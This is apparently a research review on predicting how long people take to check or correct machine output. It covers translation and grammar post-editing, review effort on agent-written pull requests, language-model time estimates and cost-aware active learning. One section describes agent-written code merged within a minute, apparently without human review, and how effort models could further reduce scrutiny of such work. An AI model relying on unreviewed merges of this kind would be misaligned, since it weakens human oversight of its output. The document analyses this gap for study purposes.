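The contest results are dated because they come from statistical systems that made many visible errors. There is little more recent evidence. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on correction time and cites two newer models for translation, by Tezcan and colleagues (2019) and Ye and colleagues (2021). The 2021 model covers English–Chinese neural translation. Both predate current language models and rely on information about the errors or edits in a translation, which is harder to obtain in advance than its length.

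When translations are good enough that most sentences need no correction, translators probably spend more of their time reading and less of it typing. Sentence length could then predict the usual time well but miss exceptions, such as a fluent sentence containing a term the translator has to look up. The seconds per word and the correlation of 0.65 may therefore no longer hold.

### Correcting grammar

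Vadehra and colleagues timed a similar task within a single language. They took 5,789 sentences from two standard tests of grammar correction and prepared three versions of each: the original and the outputs of two correction tools, GECToR and GEC-PD. Eight professional editors corrected all 17,367 versions, with a different editor for each version of a sentence. When correcting a tool's output, the editors also saw the original sentence. Their instructions were to make minimal changes and avoid rewriting.

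Starting from a tool's output saved editors about four seconds per sentence on average. They had two sentences to compare instead of one, so they must have saved more time on corrections than they spent on any extra reading. The tools date from 2019 and 2020, and a current language model might save a different amount of time.

The team then trained models to predict each correction time from the number and type of edits and the sentence's length before and after correction. The best correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.565, so the model explains about 32% of the variance. Larger neural models that took the sentences as input did no better. The simpler models had a mean absolute error of 16 to 19 seconds, which is large for a single sentence, given that the model's average predictions for various tools range from about 22 to 31 seconds. The error matters less when comparing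 tools over thousands of sentences, because random errors largely cancel.

These results exclude 334 corrections that took more than 250 seconds, about 2% of the total. Editors could take breaks, so some of these times must include pauses, but others may come from sentences that were hard to fix, the kind a triage system would most need to identify.

The model also can't be used for triage in its present form, because its features describe the finished correction, including how many words the editor changed and whether the change was to a preposition or a comma. It is meant to rank tools afterwards by estimating how long people would need to correct each tool's output.

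The number of words in the text that the editor receives is the only feature on the team's list that is clearly available beforehand. On its own, it correlates with correction time at 0.43, so it explains about 18% of the variance. The number of words edited correlates more strongly, at 0.52, but even a full list of the edits leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

When no one has corrected a tool's output, using a correction made independently of that output can make the predicted time badly wrong. Vadehra and colleagues compared outputs with such corrections when they applied their model to existing tools. For one test set, the model predicted 26.04 seconds per sentence for GPT-3.5's output and 24.53 for the original, uncorrected sentences. In an earlier study, human judges had ranked GPT-3.5 second among 15 versions of the text and the uncorrected sentences last. GPT-3.5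 rewrites freely, so its sentences differ from the reference corrections in many places, but an editor might accept them unchanged.

Another option is to predict the edits first and then the time. In one task of the 2013 contest, teams predicted which words the translator would change in the same Spanish translations. The best entry found 43% of the changed words, and 56% of the words it flagged did change. A time estimate based on such predictions would inherit their errors. A current language model could predict the edits much better by drafting a full correction, but none of these studies tests that.

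### The cost of deciding

Vadehra and colleagues conclude that rewriting, punctuation changes and working out whether a sentence needs correction at all have the greatest effect on correction time. The evidence for the last of these is indirect. In their most detailed model, which accounts for every edit, a sentence that needed no change still takes about 3 seconds less than one that needed some. Editors may spend those seconds making sure that something is wrong, clicking into the text, or rereading it after the change.

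The average time editors spent on sentences they left unchanged would be more direct evidence, because they spent all of that time checking. Vadehra and colleagues don't report this average, but they have released their data, so others could calculate it. It would be one of the few large measurements of how long professionals take to check machine-written text and accept it.

### What edit counts leave out

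Counting edits is easier than recording time, because it requires only the text before and after correction. Translation researchers often use HTER, the smallest number of edits that would turn the machine's version into the corrected one, divided by the number of words. Koponen and colleagues argue that such counts can't fully capture the effort of post-editing, because people also have to detect errors and plan how to fix them. Changing a word ending and replacing a word the machine failed to translate each count as one edit, although the second may take much more thought. The difficulty of a correction can also depend on the surrounding words.

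HTER also leaves out edits that don't appear in the final text. If a translator deletes a phrase, tries another and then restores the original, HTER counts zero edits for that phrase. Keystroke counts include these edits, but not the time spent reading or thinking.

Koponen and colleagues ranked eight translation systems separately by average correction time, HTER and keystrokes, and compared each ranking with an official one based on human judgements of quality.

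| Measure | Rank correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Correction time per sentence | 0.952 |
| Correction time per word | 0.833 |
| HTER | 0.738 |
| Keystrokes | 0.667 |

The ranking by correction time differs from the official one only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring systems. With eight systems, a few changes of position greatly change these correlations, so the exact gaps between the measures aren't reliable.

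Two of the systems show that translations needing more edits can take less time to correct. Translations from one, labelled "uow", needed an average of 89 keystrokes per sentence and had an HTER of 0.306, while those from another, "rbmt-5", needed 73 keystrokes and had an HTER of 0.291. But people corrected the uow translations faster, taking 78 seconds per sentence compared with 85, and the human judges also preferred them. A model of correction effort trained on edits would have ranked these two systems in the wrong order.

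A more basic problem with using edit counts to predict checking time is that every output a person accepts unchanged has an edit count of zero, however long the check took. For example, a translator might spend 90 seconds on one sentence, looking up a term and finding that the machine was right, and only 5 seconds on another, and change neither. A model trained on edit counts therefore can't learn which acceptable outputs take a long time to check.

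## Can review effort be predicted for AI-written code and other long outputs?

Code review leaves a more detailed public record than most kinds of checking. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and submits code on its own) proposes a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer reviews the change and merges or closes it. GitHub stores every comment and the time of every event, but not how long anyone spent reading, so researchers predict proxies for review effort instead.

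Two studies of AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model can identify the pull requests that will take a lot of review effort as soon as an agent opens them. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) finds that the information available at that point explains little of the variation in the number of comments or the time to merge.

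### Finding the costly fifth

Dao and colleagues studied 33,707 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 projects. They scored each one by its number of reviews and comments, and labelled it high-effort if its score reached the cutoff for the top 20% of the training data. Their model combined many decision trees and used features such as the number of lines added, the types of file, the agent's identity, and whether the description included a plan. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high-effort pull request above a random one of the others.

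| Test data | Size of the change alone | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.93 | 0.957 |
| Projects absent from the training data | 0.65 | 0.83 |

On later pull requests, adding the other features to size raises the score by only about 0.02. They raise it much more on unfamiliar projects, although the scores with and without them are both lower there.

The model may have done worse on unfamiliar projects because it had learned the habits of particular projects, but that can't be the main reason ranking by size also did so much worse, since ranking by size hardly requires training. The two sets of test data probably differ in other ways. Dao and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged pull requests that are really high-effort, averaged over shorter and longer lists. It was 0.87 for the unfamiliar projects.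 Together with an AUC of 0.83, that would normally mean that more than half of the test items were high-effort, not one in five.

In the study's most practical result, a maintainer who reviewed the 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest would cover 69% of the costly ones, compared with 20% for a random selection. If more than half of the pull requests were costly, reviewing 20% of them could cover at most 40% of the costly ones, so the 69% probably applies to later work in familiar projects. Maintainers who adopt the model for a project without any history of its own shouldn't expect the same result.

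Large changes attract more comments, so the model might mostly be measuring size. To test this, the team compared pull requests of similar size. Among those with 124 to 324 changed lines, about 50% of the model's top-ranked fifth needed a lot of review effort, compared with 33% of the top fifth ranked by size alone, so the other features clearly help in that range.

For changes of fewer than 51 lines, the AUC was 0.96, but only 3.5% of the highest-ranked fifth took a lot of effort to review, so a maintainer would have to open about 29 flagged changes to find one that did. High-effort small changes are so rare that even a very good ranking produces mostly false alarms. Among the high-effort pull requests that the model missed, Dao and colleagues found small, safe-looking changes that stalled because the agent couldn't deal with subjective feedback.

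Pull request descriptions were much less informative than size. CodeBERT, an older language model for code, reached an AUC of only 0.52 on unfamiliar projects using the descriptions, barely better than guessing. The team concludes that complex analysis of meaning is unnecessary for a first sorting. That seems too strong, because they didn't test a current language model, which could read the code change itself.

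### Predicting amounts

Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict how many comments pull requests by people and agents would each receive and how many hours each would take to merge. For comments, R squared was 0.20 and the mean absolute error was 1.00 comment. For merge time, R squared was 0.12 and the mean absolute error was 24 hours.

An R squared of 0.20 means the typical error (root mean square error) is about 11% smaller than from always guessing the average, and an R squared of 0.12 means it is about 6% smaller. Most pull requests receive only a few comments, so an average error of one comment may not be small, and the team doesn't report the error from a constant guess for comparison.

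They also predicted whether maintainers would accept each pull request, and their best model had an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of predicted acceptances that were correct with the share of actual acceptances that the model identified. Maintainers accepted 91.8% of this sample, so always guessing "accepted" makes the first share 0.918 and the second 1, which gives an F1 of 0.957. The model's accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for that guess. From the published figures, the model seems to have identified only about one in twenty rejected pull requests.

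The AUC for acceptance was 0.676, so the model was better than chance at ranking pull requests by how likely they were to fail. A maintainer could use it to decide which ones to look at first, but not which to accept.

### How both results can be right

Identifying the few outputs that need the most review is easier than predicting how much review each one needs. Suppose ten pull requests receive 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 45 comments. A model predicts 1 comment for each of the first eight and 8 for each of the last two. It ranks the last two above the rest, so its AUC for finding the top fifth is 1. But its R squared is only 0.21, because most of the variation comes from the pull request with 45 comments, and the prediction for that one is 37 too low.

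The two teams also predicted different things. Dao and colleagues predicted an effort score that counts reviews as well as comments, and they scored only work by agents. They report a correlation of about 0.6 between this score and size. If that is an ordinary correlation between the raw numbers, size alone explains about 36% of the variance in the score. That is nearly twice the share of variance in comments that Pansuriya and colleagues explained with all their features, so the score may simply be easier to predict than comments alone.

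The way each team divided its data probably doesn't explain why the second set of results looks worse. Pansuriya and colleagues split their pull requests at random into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four. The same project could therefore appear in both training and test data, which usually makes prediction easier. Their scores might well be lower if they tested on later work or unfamiliar projects, as the other study did.

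### Comments are not minutes

Neither study measured how many minutes people spent reviewing, and comments are a poor substitute. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests in AIDev. Of the comments that people wrote, 28% gave instructions to an agent and 7% dealt with other automated tools. The rest included both brief remarks such as "thanks" and detailed criticism.

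Bot comments can add to review effort, since someone may have to read them. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima (2026) studied 7,416 bot comments and found that pull requests with more of them took longer to resolve. But hard changes may lead to both more bot comments and longer delays, so this doesn't show how much time people spent on the comments.

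Dao and colleagues report that 99% of their labels stayed the same when they left bot messages out of their effort score. This is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding that humans participated in only 16% of a nearly identical number of agent-written pull requests. At that rate, the top 20% by human activity would have to include some pull requests with no human activity. Dao's team may have counted more kinds of human comment. Their filter may also have missed some automated accounts, since Duma's team found several registered as ordinary users.

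A third study of AIDev got a very different result again. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests from popular projects and removed only 1,249 (11%) for having no human comments. The samples differ, but part of the gap probably comes from which records each team counted as human involvement. Anyone who trains a model to predict review effort from such data has to make the same choice, and it could change the labels a great deal.

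Even a perfect count of human reviewers' comments would miss most of the work of reviewing code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment that timed code reviewers. Those who worked without an automated review took 42 minutes on average, spending about 12 minutes writing comments and the other 30 on things like reading the code. Reviewers who started from an automated review took 56 minutes on average.

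The relation between comments and minutes may also differ for AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. On average, running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones, and writing feedback ranked 0.8 places lower. The reviewers ranked the activities from memory, and rankings don't show whether total time rose or fell. But if reviewers test more and write less, a model trained on comments could underestimate how long AI-written code takes to review.

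### Hours to merge are mostly not attention

Time to merge includes nights, weekends and time spent waiting for a reviewer. Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022), in *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, tried to predict how long code changes at Meta spent in review. The strongest predictor was the day of the week, because changes submitted near a weekend often waited until Monday. After they removed weekends, neither the size of a change nor how many meetings the reviewers had predicted much. They concluded that time in review can't be modelled accurately.

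Some of the delay comes after the review is over. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) suggests that projects could shorten the time to merge by merging changes automatically once a reviewer accepts them. This would change the recorded hours but not the time anyone spends reading.

Models of completion time therefore use features that describe the queue. Those in *On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices* (2025) include the number of other open requests for the same branch and the average time earlier requests took to get approval. These features are sensible for predicting delay, which is useful for tasks such as sending reminders about overdue changes, as Microsoft's Nudge tool does. But they are little help in estimating how long a reviewer must concentrate.

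Organisations can measure attention more directly by logging how long reviewers actively examine a change. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, and separately tracked how long each change was open and how long it was in review. When Meta began showing reviewers AI-written fixes for their comments, reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared after the team hid the fixes from reviewers by default. Logs of active time, combined with features like those in the AIDev studies, would be a much better basis for a model of review effort than comment counts or elapsed hours, but nobody seems to have published such a model.

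### Learning where people did not look

Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of the agent-written pull requests merged within a minute of opening. They treat these as narrow tasks at which agents succeed. That may be true of many, but the median size of these changes was 68 lines, and a minute is very little time to review that much.

OpenAI's Codex accounts for about 98% of the pull requests merged within a minute. About 43% of its 21,799 pull requests merged that quickly, compared with 2.9% for Claude, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Perhaps many developers had already read the code in Codex before they opened the pull request, in which case GitHub didn't record the time they spent reading. Others may have merged the code without reading it.

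A maintainer who reads a change for forty minutes and merges it without comment leaves the same number of comments as one who never opens it, so a model trained on these records can't distinguish the two. If reviewers habitually approve one agent's work without checking it, and the agent's name is a feature, the model will predict that this agent's work needs little review effort. An organisation that used these predictions to allocate review time would spend even less time on the changes that reviewers had been skipping.

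But these quick merges don't explain the high AUC. Even if none of them were high-effort and the model ranked them all below every high-effort pull request, the AUC on the remaining data would be about 0.93.

Review habits also change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. AIDev dates from 2025, so a model trained on it may reflect a time when people reviewed agent-written code much less often than they do now.

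Even simple comparisons between agent-written and human-written code changes vary with the study and the definitions used. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes merged several times faster than human-written ones and attracted less discussion, whereas Pansuriya's team found that agent-written changes attracted slightly more discussion and had a longer median time to merge. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

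### Can a language model estimate the time?

A language model could read a task or an output and estimate how many minutes a person will need. This would require few or no training records. Several recent studies have tested this, but for the time people take to do a task, not to check the result.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares time estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from developers with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers drew on their knowledge of the code. The table gives the correlations with recorded time, first by rank and then on a logarithmic scale.

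| Estimator | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude with ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If the ranks are related as in normally distributed data, Claude would pick the longer of two random tasks about 65% of the time and the developers about 67%. Claude did almost as well as the developers, who knew the projects, but neither was good at it. Claude's estimates were also too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. A team with some recorded times could correct for this by spreading the estimates further apart.

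Newer models had a similar problem. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 descriptions of tasks and asked them to estimate how long experts would need. For a set of real software problems, the estimates fell in too narrow a range to distinguish the longer tasks well. For a set of hacking challenges, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

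Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring difficulty from which AI models could solve each task. They assume that the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated all three quantities from the models' successes and failures, and then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on 170 tasks with known times. The line had an R squared of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. On the hacking challenges, 92% of the resulting estimates were between half and twice the recorded time, although the team left out tasks that no model had solved.

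This method would be hard to use for checking a new AI output. Many models would have to judge the output, and seeing which ones judged it correctly requires knowing the correct verdict, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. Disagreement between the models might serve as a substitute, but Liu's team didn't study that.

The highest correlation comes from a small test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read shortened records of programming sessions, including the code changes, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR's staff, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83.

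That is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, but the two figures aren't comparable. METR compared the model's estimates with people's estimates, while Anthropic compared people's estimates with recorded times. A model's estimates can closely match people's and contain the same errors. GPT-5 also had much more information than Claude because it could see the finished code. A system that estimates checking time would also see the finished output.

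None of these tests shows that a language model can estimate checking time, which has no fixed relation to the time needed to do the work. Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how many minutes users spent in each conversation, including reading and reviewing its answers. But Anthropic had no recorded times to compare with the estimates, and it acknowledges that they leave out any checking done after the conversation. The models in all three tests date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

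### Timing people who check AI answers

Several studies record how long people take to check language model output, but they compare ways of presenting or producing the output. None tries to predict the time from features of an answer, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does.

Data from *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggest that review time varies in ways that could be predicted. People spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a response before they opened the questions about it (standard deviation 60.4). When the system had first asked them clarifying questions, the average was 55.0 seconds (standard deviation 29.3). Review time therefore depended partly on what happened before the response was written, and a model that predicts review time from the response alone would miss this.

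The spread in those times combines differences between answers, differences between people and random noise. *HANSEL* (2026) gives some evidence that checking time depends partly on the item. People verified answers from AI agents that had searched the web, and three of the tasks took significantly different times from the first one. The analysis covers only the 88 trials in which people reached the right conclusion, so it doesn't show how long they spent when they reached a wrong one.

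Longer outputs take longer to check, but there is less data on how long. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026) could make five checks on a long answer. Each check took 3.52 minutes on average with an ordinary display and 2.65 minutes with one designed to help people manage uncertainty. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), paid online workers took 129 seconds per text to mark the errors in short texts generated from data. Marking each error is more work than deciding whether a text is acceptable. In software, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used screen recordings to estimate that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they worked with AI. That figure includes correction as well as checking.

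Even good timing data would need a record of whether each check succeeded. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, highlighted the facts in a question and the places where the AI's answer used them. People verified highlighted answers in 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for plain ones, and were better at recognising correct answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people accept it. A model trained only on the times would predict that highlighted answers are quick to check, including the wrong ones that people had missed.

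## Does predicted labelling time make active learning cheaper?

In active learning, a program chooses which items people label next, and it can use predicted labelling times to make that choice. If the predictions are useful, people should need fewer hours of labelling to train a model to a given accuracy. In simulations, selection rules that account for time have cut those hours by up to 77% compared with choosing items at random. Savings with real labellers have been smaller and less reliable, and it is often unclear how much of a saving comes from the time predictions rather than from active learning itself.

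### Why uncertain items are often slow

Uncertainty sampling usually measures how unsure the model is by entropy. If the model gives an item's possible labels the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

With two possible labels, H is 1 when the model assigns each a probability of 50%, 0.47 when it assigns one of them 90%, and 0.08 when it assigns one of them 99%.

When every word in a sentence needs a label, Haertel and colleagues score the sentence by adding up the entropies of its words. A 30-word sentence with an entropy of 0.1 per word scores 3, while a 5-word sentence with 0.4 per word scores 2, even though its words are four times as uncertain. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) tried several uncertainty measures at MITRE, a US research organisation, and all but one favoured longer sentences.

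Uncertain items also tend to be harder for people. *How well does active learning actually work?* (Baldridge and Palmer, 2009) had two linguists label the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. Without suggestions from a program, one linguist matched the reference labels 70% of the time on randomly chosen clauses and 61% on uncertain ones. The other scored 74% and 60%. Items that people often get wrong probably take longer to label with the same care.

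Whether this cancels the benefit of active learning depends on what a project pays for. Haertel and colleagues simulated part-of-speech tagging under three payment schemes. If labellers earn a fixed amount per sentence, choosing the longest sentences works rather well. If they are paid per word, that strategy is worse than random choice. If they are paid per corrected tag, random choice is slightly cheaper than any of the active methods, because those all pick sentences that need many corrections. An hourly wage combines the three schemes, since people spend time on each sentence, word and correction.

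### Putting time into the choice

The most common remedy is to divide an item's expected benefit by its predicted labelling time. Suppose one item has an entropy of 0.9 and takes 90 seconds to label, while another has an entropy of 0.5 and takes 20 seconds. Uncertainty sampling picks the first. Dividing by time gives the first item a score of 0.9/90 = 0.010 per second and the second 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the program picks the second. A person could label four items like the second, with a combined entropy of 2.0, in less time than the first item takes.

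Doubling both predicted times would leave the choice unchanged, because only their ratio matters. The quick item's score is 2.5 times the slow item's, so the choice reverses if the predicted time is more than 50 seconds for the quick item or less than 36 seconds for the slow one. Two smaller errors in opposite directions can also reverse it. With predictions of 55 seconds for the slow item and 32 for the quick one, the scores are 0.0164 and 0.0156, and the slow item is chosen.

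Models of labelling time often make both of these errors, because a model with limited information predicts times that are too close to the average. If predicted and actual times are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with well-calibrated predictions and a correlation of 0.63, the program would choose the slow item in about half of the pairs with these entropies and actual times. Settles and colleagues reached almost the same correlation for news articles, but for times in seconds rather than their logarithms.

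The ratio rule also tends to select items whose times the model has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 equally informative sentences each take 60 seconds to label, but the model predicts 30 seconds for a random half of them and 120 for the rest. The program picks only sentences predicted to take 30 seconds, so labelling 100 of them takes 100 minutes instead of the expected 50. An organisation should therefore compare predicted and actual times for the items the program selects, since a model that is accurate on average for random items can still underestimate the times for these. The effect isn't always large. For the selected head scans, the estimated total time was close to the actual total.

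In *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, Tomanek and Hahn (2010) tested the ratio rule and two alternatives. They used times recorded in their earlier experiment, in which students marked names in news reports.

One alternative is to exclude every sentence that takes longer than a set cap and then use ordinary uncertainty sampling. About three-quarters of the sentences took less than 7.5 seconds. With the cap at that level, the trained model's F1 score never rose above 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a 10-second cap and 0.88 for a 15-second one. The 15-second cap excluded fewer than a tenth of the sentences and in practice did not change which ones were chosen. A tight cap saved time at first, but the program soon ran out of sentences that were both quick and useful. A tight cap also excludes very informative sentences that are only slightly over the limit.

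The other alternative is to rank the items twice, once by usefulness and once by speed, and add the ranks with weights:

score = α × (usefulness rank) + (1 − α) × (speed rank)

Suppose that, among 100 items, one ranks 90 for usefulness and 20 for speed, while another ranks 60 and 95, where higher ranks are better. With α, the weight on usefulness, at 0.75, the useful but slow item scores higher, at 72.5 to 68.75. With α at 0.5, the quick item scores higher, at 77.5 to 55. In the test, equal weights did no better than random choice. A weight of 0.75 on usefulness gave clear savings early on but eventually did worse than ignoring time.

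Ranks avoid the problem of comparing entropy with seconds, which are different units, but they also discard the size of each difference. An item that takes one second longer than its neighbour can lose as much rank as one that takes ten minutes longer. (Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman took another approach for images and subtracted the cost from the benefit, which requires an exchange rate between the two.)

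### Why the ratio rule can fail

Settles and colleagues tested the ratio rule on their timed news articles, sentences and email signatures, with discouraging results. On two of the three tasks, plain uncertainty sampling saved no time compared with random choice. On news articles, the ratio rule beat random choice with recorded times but not with predicted ones. On email signatures, it did worse than random choice even with recorded times.

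According to Clancy and colleagues, Settles's team attributed the failure to the difficulty of estimating how long new material would take to label. That fits the news articles, where success depended only on whether the program had the real times. It can't explain the result for the signatures, whose times were the easiest to predict, because even perfect predictions would have led to worse results than random choice.

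Tomanek and Hahn suggest that the fault lies in the measure of benefit that is divided by labelling time. Settles's team based this measure on the model's confidence in its labels for a whole sequence of words. This kind of score can rank sentences sensibly, which is enough for ordinary uncertainty sampling. But dividing the score by time also requires that an item with twice the score be about twice as useful for training, which it is not guaranteed to be.

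Tomanek and Hahn tested the idea with a score u, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its best guess for the whole sentence. When they divided u by the recorded labelling time, the results were worse than random choice. They then replaced u with

benefit = e^(20u)

and the same rule beat ordinary uncertainty sampling. With this formula, increasing u by 0.035 doubles the estimated benefit, which is enough to make up for a sentence taking twice as long. The original score had given far too much weight to time. For instance, raising u from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the uncorrected benefit by only 10%, so a very uncertain sentence would lose to a fairly uncertain one that was slightly shorter.

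This is good evidence that the measure of benefit matters, because the recorded times were the same in both tests. But it is only a likely explanation for the signatures, since Tomanek and Hahn didn't rerun the original experiment. They also chose the number 20 by comparing the score with another measure of uncertainty (the correlation between the two rose from 0.65 to 0.90), not with how much each sentence improved the model. A different project would need to find its own formula.

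Another possibility is that benefit and time rise together. If an item with twice the entropy always takes twice as long to label, every item has the same ratio of entropy to time. The choice of items then depends on small errors in both numbers, and even knowing the exact times can't make it better than random.

### Large savings in simulation

The largest reported time saving comes from Haertel and colleagues, who simulated the correction of part-of-speech tags in newspaper text. Their best method, which divided a sentence's uncertainty by its length, reached 96.5% accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random selection.

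The test used correct tags from an existing collection instead of having people label sentences, and the hours came from the loosely fitting formula of Ringger's team. If the formula's errors are random, they will largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, and the 77% may be about right. But if uncertain sentences take people longer than their length and number of corrections imply, the formula underestimates the time active learning takes, and the real saving would be smaller.

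Dividing by length also only approximates dividing by time, because the formula adds a fixed 12.57 seconds to every sentence. A 5-word sentence that needs no corrections takes 6.3 seconds per word, and a 30-word one takes 4.2. The method therefore underestimates how long short sentences take relative to long ones.

The time saved also depended on the target accuracy. At low accuracies, random selection took the least time. Uncertainty sampling based on summed entropy saved time only once accuracy reached about 91%. A model trained on very few examples is poor at identifying the most useful examples to label, and an organisation that wants only a rough model may not need active learning at all.

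Tomanek and Hahn's simulation is more realistic because it used recorded labelling times. They started each run with 20 labelled sentences, let the program choose the rest from a collection of about 3,100, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the labelling time needed to reach an F1 score of 0.85.

| Method | Labelling time (seconds) | Saving over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | more than 6,060 | none |
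| Ratio rule, person labels whole sentences | 3,410 | 44% |
| Ratio rule, person labels only the uncertain words | 2,806 | 54% |

The last method includes a second way of saving time that doesn't depend on predicting labelling time. After choosing a sentence, the program fills in the labels it is confident about and leaves the other words to the person. The person still has to read enough of the sentence to understand those words, so the extra ten percentage points may be hard to achieve in practice.

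The 44% also can't all be due to the use of labelling times, because it is measured against random choice, and ordinary uncertainty sampling saved time on this task too. Taking time into account improved on ordinary uncertainty sampling only during the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds of labelling, depending on the uncertainty measure. Tomanek and Hahn think the program then ran short of sentences that were both quick to label and informative, and they expect the gains to last longer with larger collections. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

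More importantly, the program knew exactly how long each sentence would take. Tomanek and Hahn point out that a real project would have to estimate the times, and they planned to repeat the work with a cost model based on eye-tracking. Their result shows how much an organisation could save with perfect time predictions. Settles's results on news articles show that such a saving can disappear when predictions are imperfect.

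### Tests with people at work

Medical text provides the most direct evidence from real labellers. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (2017), two nurses marked medical terms. A new active learning method had outperformed both random choice and an older active method in simulation, but with the nurses, active learning did not always beat random choice. The paper concludes that the extra time needed to label the selected sentences strongly offset the extra information in them, and that the program should have estimated this time.

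Two nurses are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also tested the methods in different weeks, with four half-hour sessions in each week's main test, so practice could have influenced the comparison even though the nurses had training and warm-up exercises. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text* (2015), a dissertation on the same task, reports better results for a new method, which saved about 33% of estimated labelling time in simulation and up to about 26.5% of actual labelling time for one of its users.

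Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) then added the missing time estimate in *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*. They predicted labelling time from the words and grammar of each sentence and combined the prediction with a measure of how informative the sentence was. They tested the method in simulation on a public collection of clinical text, and then with people.

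The simulation compared the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the model's average performance during labelling. The new method scored up to 5.6% higher than random choice and up to 4.9% higher than active learning that ignored time. In the user study, it reduced labelling time by 20.5% to 30.2% compared with random choice.

This is the best evidence that predicting labelling times can help real labellers, because the program had to predict the times and people did the labelling. But the user study compared the new method only with random choice, so ordinary active learning might have saved some of the same time. The nurses' results make it less likely that ordinary active learning would have saved all of it, though the users and the selection methods differed between the studies. A user study with three groups (random choice, active learning without predicted times, and active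 learning with them) would measure how much of the saving comes from the predictions.

Wei and colleagues also found that real labelling was far more complex than the simulation. Users' accuracy, tiredness, and physical and mental condition all had a noticeable effect. A program that keeps sending difficult sentences may tire people more quickly, and a simulation based on times from ordinary work would not capture this.

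### A negative result from MITRE

Clancy and colleagues considered adding active learning to MITRE's labelling software and decided against it. Their simulations showed the usual large savings when they counted sentences, but much smaller savings when they counted words. When they counted the edits needed to correct the program's labels, one common form of uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice and another did about the same as random choice.

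They chose edits because of an experiment with eight colleagues, who each spent about 70 minutes correcting names that a program had marked in news articles. The number of edits predicted correction time better than the number of words did. Predictions from a model that combined these and other measures had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual times, although some of the measures were available only after the work was finished.

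The result is weaker than it looks. The experiment didn't test whether active learning saves people time, because nobody in it worked on items chosen by active learning. In addition, a measure of effort that counts only edits is bound to make uncertainty sampling look laborious, because the method selects sentences that the program has probably labelled wrongly. Haertel and colleagues also found no saving when they counted only corrections, but a 77% saving when their formula included the time to read each word.

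The experiment does reveal another drawback of active learning. Each person corrected whole documents for half of the time and separate segments for the other half. Correcting segments improved the trained model more per word labelled, but correcting whole documents improved it slightly more per minute. Clancy and colleagues warn against relying on their significance test because the measurements weren't independent, but separate segments at least lose their apparent advantage when measured by time. People presumably lose time finding their place and working out the context when they move between unrelated sentences, as most active learning methods require.

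The MITRE report also says that no published work suggested active learning reduces the time needed to mark names in text. Tomanek and Hahn had reported such a reduction two years earlier, though only in simulation. MITRE's objections were still reasonable, because its developers would also have had to make people wait while the program retrained and reranked the remaining text.

### Differences between labellers

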